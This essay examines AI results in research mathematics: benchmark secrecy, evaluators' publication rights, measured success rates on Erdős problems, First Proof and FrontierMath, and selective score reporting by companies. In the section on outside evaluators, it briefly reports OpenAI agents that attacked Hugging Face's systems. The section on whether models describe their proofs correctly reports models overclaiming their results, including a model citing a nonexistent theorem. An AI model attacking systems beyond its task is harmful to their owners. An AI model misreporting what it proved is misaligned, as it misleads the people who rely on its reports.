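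Outsiders may have to wait for an explanation even after a company announces a result. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024. More than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published its methods. Portegies, whom the magazine interviewed, blamed commercial interest for a retreat "behind closed doors".

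### FrontierMath and its contributors

The clearest known secrecy clause in AI mathematics concealed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard set of test problems. Epoch AI commissioned several hundred difficult questions with known answers for it from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning the funding, then disclosed it on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test.

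In January 2025 an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that contributors hadn't known whom they were working for. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming the sponsor, or revealing the sponsor's access to the data, until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was providing money, and it hadn't named the lab. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

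OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI held out for independent testing. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the material. None of this shows that OpenAI broke that promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician at the time, thought the score was genuine but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

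The secrecy still did harm. Contributors had no chance to decide whether to help OpenAI, and for the first six weeks readers couldn't know that a company the benchmark would rank had paid for it. OpenAI also owned the questions it had commissioned, so Epoch AI couldn't simply give OpenAI's rivals the same access.

### What evaluators may publish now

Evaluators and AI companies were still arguing over publication rights in autumn 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators working on their premises might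 carry secrets to rivals. Most of what is public concerns safety evaluators, who test whether models are dangerous, but somebody testing an unreleased model on mathematics would raise the same worry.

Both companies disputed parts of this, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek to approve whole reports but usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

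The wording of the contracts would largely show what evaluators may publish, but accounts of it conflict. Stan writes that a contract seen by Reuters lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) also relies on Reuters, but says some contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's account is more plausible because it describes an ordinary confidentiality clause and fits OpenAI's stated practice of removing secrets.

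Radar Digital also describes how such terms worked in one case. In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and after it commented on the draft, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said the report marked every omission relevant to their conclusions, but readers may still wonder how the tone had changed.

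In November OpenAI named METR and three other organisations as its first embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication and for "responsible disclosure periods". Such periods usually give a company time to fix a problem before anyone makes it public. A mathematics score would give the company nothing to fix, unless it wanted to improve the model.

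Contracts don't always prevent evaluators from publishing poor results. Epoch AI had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release and still published the model's low score on Bloom's Erdős problems. The public can't tell whether other evaluators obtained worse scores that were never published.

### The 2025 Olympiad

Competition organisers have a different reason to want AI results delayed. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the organisers wanted the public to hear about the students before the AI systems. OpenAI announced on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, that its experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

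People close to the contest then said that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had respected the organisers' request by holding back its result until independent experts had verified it and the students had received their acclaim. He said DeepMind had since received permission to announce.

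Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company had not been in touch with the organisers about taking part. He had told one organiser about the announcement beforehand, who asked OpenAI to wait until the ceremony was over. Brown said that OpenAI did wait and that nobody asked for a longer delay. Both accounts can be true if the organisers sent the longer request only to companies that had arranged official marking with them. In that case OpenAI broke no agreement, but it gained two days of attention because it had not made one.

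OpenAI gave up an official mark and had three former medallists grade its answers, while the contest's own coordinators graded DeepMind's by the official scheme, which outsiders couldn't see. This made OpenAI's claim somewhat weaker when it appeared, although the company also published its proofs for anyone to read. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used or whether people had helped.

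## Counts of attempts and controlled tests: how often the models succeed

Outsiders can estimate how often AI models solve mathematical problems by collecting reports of people's attempts, or by choosing a list of problems in advance, testing the models on it themselves and publishing every result. The rates they found in 2026 range from about 1% to 98%, mostly because the problems differed.

### What people had tried by January 2026

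Early in January 2026, hobbyists using GPT-5.2 Pro began solving open Erdős problems. Tao called the solution to problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, but warned that people rarely publish negative results, while positive ones go viral. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported his remarks and described a new database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which tracks attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI. The success rate in the database was 1 to 2%, and the successes were mostly on the easier problems. At that rate, ten solutions would take about 500 to 1,000 attempts.

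If the database relies on people reporting their own attempts, the true rate was probably lower still, because people have little reason to report failed attempts. But some failures may have been the user's fault. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two of the most successful hobbyists, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it the problem was unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was.

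Tao gave a similar figure for a slightly different measure, estimating that 1 to 2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. Bloom's site then listed about 700 open problems, so his estimate comes to between 7 and 14 problems.

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* also gives Tao's reasons why solving an Erdős problem may be less impressive than it sounds. The problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones, so 50 years without a solution may not show that a problem is hard. Tao also noticed that the more of the work an AI had done, the simpler the solution tended to be. He attributed this partly to selection, since a program working alone can easily go through hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward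 solutions.

Sometimes the solution already exists, as it did for problem 333. Barreto announced on Christmas morning 2025 that a model had solved it, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now made this mistake twice. He and Price then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

These figures also can't be generalized to all of mathematics. Erdős problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other fields.

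Tao took up the same concerns in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. As *FrontierMath Erdős* summarises it, he found four shortcomings in the evidence that AI can do research mathematics:

- Reporting bias. He had already warned of this in January.
- Cost. People often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- Human guidance. Most of these projects probably involved skilled mathematicians, who may have steered the model towards the answer.
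- Contamination. Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, who wrote the paper, add a fifth shortcoming, which is that people rarely try different models on the same problems. This makes it hard to tell which model is best or when models first became able to solve a given problem. A database of attempts helps with the first shortcoming but much less with the others.

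### DeepMind's run on 353 Erdős statements

In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its most capable agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent searched for formal proofs, and the team ran it on every Erdős statement that contributors to an open-source library had translated into Lean. The team therefore couldn't have picked problems that suited its agent, although the contributors may have started with the ones easiest to translate.

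The agent's nine successes out of 353 give a success rate of 2.5%. *FrontierMath Erdős* later judged that these covered seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. In a fifth, "density" could have three meanings, and the agent settled the question for two. It answered two of the three parts of problem 12. For problem 138 it resolved only a variant, and Bloom later included the main question in his list of the hardest and most interesting open problems. Counting only the four unambiguous resolutions gives a rate of 4 out of 353, or 1.1%.

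Lean can't decide between 1.1% and 2.5%, because a mathematician has to judge whether each formal statement amounts to the problem that Erdős posed.

The same team solved 44 of 492 integer-sequence conjectures, or 8.9%, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the sequence conjectures are "of uncertain mathematical significance". DeepMind published both results, but a company that wanted to impress the public could truthfully quote only the 8.9%.

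The cost per success includes the cost of the failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the whole run cost about $106,000, or roughly $12,000 for each of the nine successes. If only the four clear successes are counted, the figure is roughly $26,000 each.

### A fixed list of hard problems

Bloom had criticised people for using his website as a test of AI, because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, he went through the 652 problems still open and picked those he thought hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

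The test addresses Tao's complaints fairly directly. Epoch AI fixed the list and the budget before it ran the models, published the code and gave the models no human guidance. Nobody had published a solution to any of the problems, so a model couldn't recall one. Each model could use a computer algebra system and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. A separate program checked each submission in Lean and rejected, for example, proofs that redefined a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

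Because FrontierMath Erdős accepts disproofs as well as proofs, nearly every problem in it should be solvable in principle. Epoch AI's older test of 50 open problems instead requires a model to produce a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of those problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect mathematician might score only 60%.

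The 68 entries cover only 65 problems, because one problem is split into two parts and another appears three times. The repeated problem asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the list treats each possibility as a separate conjecture. A model that proved one of them would also disprove the other two, and so would gain 4.4 percentage points from a single discovery.

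That is more than any model scored. With one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Astra disproved problem 74, about infinite graphs, in 15 hours for $218. It proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247.

With so few successes, the true rate is uncertain. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, two successes would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference between two successes and none. That difference alone could easily be luck, but in Epoch AI's later attempts, Astra solved problem 74 all six times and problem 126 all four times, each time for less than $300, while the four other models failed on both.

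Even the score of two depended on a pricing correction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra had solved a third problem in this run, but at a true cost of $405, so Epoch AI removed it from the score. Epoch AI accepted that this correction was imperfect, because the running total of spending shown to Astra was also too low, and Astra might have worked differently if it had known how little money was left.

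### Two headlines from one model

The problem Epoch AI removed was problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18, and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. Powers of two have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no other numbers could do much better. Astra showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. This result doesn't count towards the 3%, although the problem was probably the oldest open Erdős problem and a company would surely have led an announcement with it.

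Epoch AI published its further attempts separately from the benchmark score and listed the cost of each success. The same experiments can therefore produce very different numbers, depending on which attempts are counted.

| What one counts | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Conjectures solved in one attempt for at most $300 | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Conjectures solved in that run at any price | 3 of 68 (4%) |
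| Conjectures solved at least once in all attempts | 5 of 68 (7%) |
| Successful attempts at those five conjectures | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Cheapest success on each of the five, added together | $1,586 |
| Cost of all attempts | Over $220,000 |

A company with these results could truthfully have announced that its model had solved five important Erdős problems, including the oldest, for a total of $1,586. That total leaves out the failures and the more expensive successes. With those included, each solved problem cost about $44,000. Epoch AI's own headline figure was 3%, and it called breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon".

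The company's version would also leave out the other 63 conjectures. Epoch AI tried 56 of them between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. This is evidence against the idea that Astra has a small chance of solving each problem on the list and only needs enough tries. It solved two problems every time and three others some of the time, but none of the rest.

Other people then tried the same conjectures. By 29 October, the web page for *FrontierMath Erdős* listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI had already reported solving five. The 17 can't be compared with Astra's two, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts its solutions took.

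### First Proof in February: a test without rules

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research that they had already solved but not published. Each has a proof of roughly five pages or less, and most are lemmas, the intermediate steps in a larger argument. These questions are much closer to a mathematician's daily work than Bloom's list of famous conjectures, and because they have all been solved, a model's failure can't be explained by the problem being impossible.

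The organisers had tried about 20 questions on public models before choosing the ten. They posted the questions in early February and gave everyone about a week before releasing their own answers. They warned against treating the result as a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and they had no formal way to grade the answers.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later it said that at least five of them (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably correct. By then it no longer stood by its answer to problem 2.

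The five successes came from more than one version of the model, which was still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it solved two of the problems at first and at least three more as training continued, with problem 4 solved two days after problem 6. Staff also guided and selected some of the attempts. So "five out of ten" measures what OpenAI's staff and a rapidly changing model could do together in a week, and any single version working alone might have solved fewer. But OpenAI published all ten attempts, so anyone could examine the failures, which a list of successes would have left out.

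Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the participants' models together solved at least six of the ten problems. The organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to check, and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work humans had done.

### First Proof in June: referees and fixed conditions

For the next round, the organisers ran every system themselves. They gave each system ten new problems and 24 hours, with no further prompting. They tested only public models and programs built on them, and turned down offers to test companies' internal models. One of the organisers, Lauren Williams of Harvard, told Moskowitz that a public service for mathematicians should test models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the project money without conditions.

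About 30 mathematicians refereed the answers as journals referee papers, without knowing which system had written each one. At least two referees read each answer, and the editors then gave it a verdict of essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two counted as a pass. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported that 7 of the 10 problems had at least one passing answer.

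No single system solved seven. Counting the editors' verdicts separately for each system gives these results:

| System | Passing answers | Total cost | Cost per passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

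Overall, 17 of 39 answers passed, or 44%. To get seven out of ten, a mathematician would have to run all four systems and recognise the correct answers. Someone with only a ChatGPT subscription would have got five. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system both use GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model, and they cost 27 and 41 times as much as using it alone. ProofCouncil got one more pass than GPT-5.5 Pro alone, and the UCLA system got no more. Server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, which the organisers think it would plausibly have solved, and at least four of Momus's calls showed signs of a fault that corrupted its run.

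With only ten problems, one or two debatable verdicts matter. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and even the human authors had only a partial answer. ProofCouncil's answer covered some of the cases but missed what the authors considered their main idea, a connection to a well-known conjecture. The referees passed it because what it proved was correct and new. Anyone who required the authors' result would count six solved problems instead of seven.

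Contamination was hard to prevent even though the solutions were unpublished. Richard Schwartz, who set problem 2, had adapted it from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had already solved in print. Three systems passed, all by translating his published proof to the new setting. One followed it line by line in places, with the same labels, and never cited him. The organisers noted that a human who submitted such a paper would be accused of plagiarism. They had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" because of bad citations, so these answers count as successes. They are good evidence that the models can adapt a known argument, but weak evidence that they could have invented it. By contrast, ProofCouncil solved problem 5, on random processes, using a different approach from the authors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

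The organisers' selection of problems probably lowered the scores. Before making the final choice, they had the authors try the candidates on several strong models, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a reference that nearly settled it. The models had solved none of the ten that remained. A mathematician who gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro every lemma that came up in a month's work might therefore see it succeed more than half the time.

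### Whether the models describe their proofs correctly

Anyone who runs a model on hundreds of problems must decide which answers an expert should check, and the quickest way is to read the model's own description of what it has proved. If that description is unreliable, people will announce false proofs or spend weeks finding the correct ones among the answers.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Each model tried each problem once, with up to 12 hours and no internet access. Four AI models then judged every answer. They recorded an overclaim when an answer's conclusion went beyond what its argument supported, for instance when it treated a check of finitely many cases as proof for infinitely many.

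This table shows, for four of the seven models, how often each judge found an overclaim among the answers on which it reached a decision.

| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 46% | 40% | 73% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30% | 73% | 93% | 77% |

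The four judges disagree too much to establish how often GLM-5.3-Flash overclaims, but all of them found far fewer overclaims in the two OpenAI models' answers. Favouritism can't easily explain this, since only one judge came from OpenAI and the other three, all Chinese models, agreed with it. A user who posted everything GLM-5.3-Flash described as proved would often be wrong, and would make far fewer false claims by using Astra instead.

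The same judges thought Astra had solved 14.0% of the problems on average, compared with 2 to 7% for the other models. This figure needs more caution because no human expert had checked the answers and, as Li and colleagues point out, four AI judges may all make the same mistake. The judges' counts for Astra also ranged from 9 to 15 solutions, and all four agreed on eight.

The average also combines two fields with very different success rates. According to the judge Qwen3.8-Max, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to their choice of problems. They wanted solutions that would be easy to check, which in mathematics led them to old and famous conjectures such as Goldbach's, from 1742. Many of the physics problems only asked for an extension of a recent construction.

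First Proof's referees found similar faults in answers from public models. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4 relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and the paper doesn't contain it. On problem 5, the model's supposedly complete proof misquoted a result at the crucial step, an error the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find. ProofCouncil, which is built mainly on the same model, made clear that its answer to problem 4 was incomplete. Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that the answers tended to handle routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones.

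### Do these tests underestimate the models?

AI companies could object that tests with small budgets, strict rules and public models make AI look weaker than it is, and they would be partly right.

Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their test may substantially underestimate mathematical ability because it requires formal proofs. But OpenProblemBench doesn't require them, and Astra solved only 2% of the famous mathematical conjectures there, according to one judge, compared with 3% of the problems on Bloom's list. The problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of Astra's failures came from not finding a proof rather than from not formalising one.

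Formalising is also becoming easier for the models. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that Astra's successor completed 49 of 56 research-level formalisation tasks, while GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 48. One of the tasks was a theorem from 2006 that nobody had formalised before. Most of the tasks are published theorems, so the models can start from a known proof. Even so, difficulty with Lean would be a less convincing explanation for a low score from these models than from those that Epoch AI tested.

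A better objection is the test's limited budget. After OpenAI announced its ten August results, its researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post, which thezvi reproduced, that the company had also tried other major problems without success. He added that it hadn't spent much on each one and that "it's possible to push test-time compute much further", meaning the computing a model uses while it works on a problem. OpenAI did so in September, when it spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes effort. A test with a limit of $300 per problem can't predict what a company will achieve with that kind of budget, though $300 is closer to what most mathematicians could afford.

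When Epoch AI made extra attempts and spent over ten times as much, the number of solved conjectures rose from two to five. Two of the three additional problems were each solved in only one of three attempts, and the cheapest success on each of the three cost more than $300. The spending also covered 172 failed attempts on other problems. Epoch AI varied the agent's set-up along with the budget, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the money alone.

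Leaving out internal models has the largest effect on estimates of what the best AI can do. First Proof's June results did not show what OpenAI's unreleased models could do, although one of them had produced the unit distance disproof that OpenAI announced three weeks earlier. FrontierMath Erdős did include a model before its release, but within five weeks OpenAI published a newer model's solutions to many of the same problems. The tests were accurate for the models their organisers ran, but they soon became out of date as a guide to what the best AI could do.

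The tests can also overstate the models' ability. They all give the model a precise question, and mathematicians often spend more effort on finding the right question than on answering it. Moskowitz quotes Nikhil Srivastava, another First Proof organiser, as saying that a colleague used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months and that one of them was really good.

### Which scores are out of date

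The rate of 1 to 2% in Ivanisvili and Seven's database dates from January 2026 and is weak evidence about current models. At that time, Tao thought that even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of reach, but four months later OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Newer models have also replaced those tested in the June round of First Proof, but nobody can fairly repeat that test because the organisers have published the solutions.

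Progress has been fastest on questions with known answers. GPT-5.2 Pro once held the record on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard questions of this kind. It solved 15 of 48 (31%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI had access to 28 of those problems and their solutions, but this doesn't seem to have helped, since the model solved 18% of them and 50% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 98%. A pre-release version of the same model had just scored 3% on Bloom's list. A company that quoted only the 98% would give the impression that the model could do almost anything in mathematics, even though the model still failed at nearly all the important open problems it tried on a small budget.

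On 30 November, Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) reported that a project called LuminaBench had used Astra's successor to solve 15 open problems in three days, with proofs checked in Lean. That is fast, but we can't compare it with Astra's 3% without knowing how hard the problems were and how many others the project tried.

A fixed list also gets harder to use as its problems are solved. Later models may learn a published proof in training, so Epoch AI plans to leave solved problems out when it compares models trained after the proof was published. This prevents models from scoring by memory, but it also removes the problems that AI has found easiest. A new model that could solve only the 17 conjectures solved by October would score 25% on the original list and zero on the remaining 51.

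## Surveys of model releases: which benchmark scores companies choose to show

When a company releases a model, it usually describes the model's mathematical ability with benchmark scores. A score is the percentage of a fixed set of problems that the model gets right, so it has a denominator, which a list of solved problems lacks. But the company still makes choices that can raise or lower it:

- Which test to show. A company that has run 20 tests can publish its five best scores.
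- Which version or part of the test. Epoch AI's FrontierMath had 180 problems in November 2024 and 290 three months later.
- How many tries to allow. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of FrontierMath's hardest tier in each of two runs, but 17% in at least one of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.
- Which tools to provide. One problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, asks how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. This is hard by hand but easy with a short program. In a review that xAI paid for, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, the reviewer advised readers to disregard the AIME scores that xAI's model had achieved with a programming tool.
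- How much computing to use. Even Epoch AI's own limit on most of FrontierMath rose from 100,000 tokens per problem in July 2025 to a million by November, as a table in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) records.
- Who marks the answers. xAI announced a score of 62% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that requires proofs, after grading the answers itself.
- Which version of the model to test. It may not be the one on sale.
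- Which rival models to show beside it, and where to get their scores.

### What companies showed in 2025

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded which benchmarks companies mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. They chose 11 developers by their standing in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and their presence in Stanford's list of notable models. The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers read the main announcement of each of 139 releases by hand, counting variants such as "Pro" and "Flash" as separate releases if the company made separate claims about them. They found 231 different benchmarks across the announcements, and no benchmarks for 27 of the releases.

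Of the benchmarks surveyed, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one company's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Someone comparing two companies' models will therefore find many scores that were published for only one of them.

The 63.2% figure gives every benchmark equal weight, however often it appears. AIME 2025, the most popular test, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, but it counts as one benchmark out of 231, the same as a test that one company used once. Readers therefore see shared tests more often than the figure implies. But the figure also hides some scores that can't be compared, because Baack and colleagues usually treated different ways of scoring a test as the same benchmark. If one company allowed a single try and another allowed 64, the survey would still count them as using the same test.

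Only 35 of the 139 releases were closed models, whose makers do not publish the weights. Closed models had more benchmarks in common. Of the benchmarks used for them, 23.7% appeared in just one such release, compared with 39.3% for open-weight models. The overall figures therefore probably exaggerate how much companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic differ in the tests they show.

Four of the 15 most popular benchmarks test only mathematics (AIME 2025, AIME 2024, MATH and HMMT 2025), and another six include it among other subjects. But the school contests were already nearly useless for telling the best models apart. In its review of xAI's model, Epoch AI looked at 105 problems from AIME, HMMT and a practice version of AIME, and found only four that no model had ever solved. Perhaps partly for this reason, companies mentioned mathematics tests less and tests of agents more as 2025 went on.

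Companies also wrote some of the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own models, including ten from OpenAI. A company might write its own test to favour tasks its model does well or to measure something no public test covers, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in release announcements now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their counts are consistent with this, but the variety of benchmarks doesn't by itself prove that companies are hiding bad scores. Their definition of a release covers image, audio and video models as well as text models, and these need different tests. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, and one published in November had little time to appear in a second announcement. Companies also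 have good reason to drop a test once every model does well on it.

To show that companies conceal scores, researchers would need scores that the companies had measured and left out. The survey covers only what companies advertised. It excludes model cards, which are more technical documents and may include some of the missing scores. An outsider could run the same tests on every model and check whether each one did worse on the tests its maker left out. That would be expensive, but it would be a much better test for concealment than counting benchmarks.

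### OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model and announced a score of "a shade over 25%" on FrontierMath, as Fortune (2025) put it. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Other companies' models scored less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI then ran its own test and got about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing or better software around the model. It may also have used the 180 problems in the benchmark's November 2024 version, whereas Epoch AI used the later set of 290. The model itself had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own reasoning puzzles, said the public o3 was a different model and every public version used less computing than the one it had tested. Wenda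 Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

The change in the problem set probably can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems, and a tenth of 290 is 29. If the larger set includes the smaller one, a model that could still solve those 45 would score at least 15.5% on the larger set, even if it failed all 110 new problems. The public o3 must then have been weaker, or had less time or worse tools.

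OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said on the livestream that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". But people remembered the 25%, which described a model nobody could buy. By April, that figure could also have led customers to choose o3 for mathematics over OpenAI models that did better on this test. Crouse reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that, in Epoch AI's results, the smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, and o3 came third, behind both o4-mini and o3-mini.

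The same thing had happened with o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool, while Epoch AI got 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by a former Olympiad medallist, reports that the public version did badly on school problems that required proofs. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than users could.

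### Where the scores stand now

FrontierMath scores have since risen far above the disputed 10% and 25%. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90% by summer 2026 and that OpenAI's latest models score slightly higher. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, rounded from 97.6%. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, but Epoch AI normally excludes the two it has made public from the score, so 97.6% means Astra solved 40 out of 41.

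FrontierMath scores from before June 2026 aren't directly comparable with later ones. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI released a new version that month after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. On Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven. A month earlier, Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents for research mathematicians, had solved 23 of the 48 problems then in use, or 48%. The changes could have raised that score to at most 35 out of 41, or 85%, if the system had failed all 19 faulty problems and its answers to the 12 corrected ones had been right all along. The real effect was surely much smaller, but part of the rise in scores since May may come from corrections to the test.

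The 48% score also came from an unusual test setup. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, without letting Google's developers see them. Google therefore couldn't pick the best of several runs. But the staff used Google's interface instead of Epoch AI's standard software, which stops a model after a fixed number of tokens. The score shows what the whole system could do, and comparing it with a single model's score under Epoch AI's limit can't show whose model is better at mathematics.

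### A rival's score that kept changing

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra is a more recent example of how settings affect comparisons. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from 3 September with the version online a day later. Astra's Tier 4 score stayed the same, but two other models' scores changed. Each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so readers can convert the percentages back into numbers of problems.

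| Version of OpenAI's page | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 pm | 40 of 41 | 36 (87.8%) | 34 (83%) |
| 3 September, about 5:17 pm | 40 of 41 | 32 (78%) | 33 (80.5%) |
| 4 September | 40 of 41 | 34 (83%) | 34 (83%) |
| Later version | 40 of 41 | 36 (87.8%) | 34 (83%) |

Astra's lead over Anthropic's model grew from four problems to eight within about three hours, then shrank back to four. OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, software and run. It said its changes were meant to give the best estimate of what users could get.

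Chance could produce a change of this size. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each of 41 problems, the scores from two runs will differ by at least four problems roughly a quarter of the time. Real models tend to solve the same problems again, so the true chance is probably lower. The changes also didn't all favour OpenAI. Two Anthropic models gained on a health test, and OpenAI's Sol briefly lost a point in mathematics. I wouldn't read the episode as an attempt to make a rival look bad, particularly since the original figure returned.

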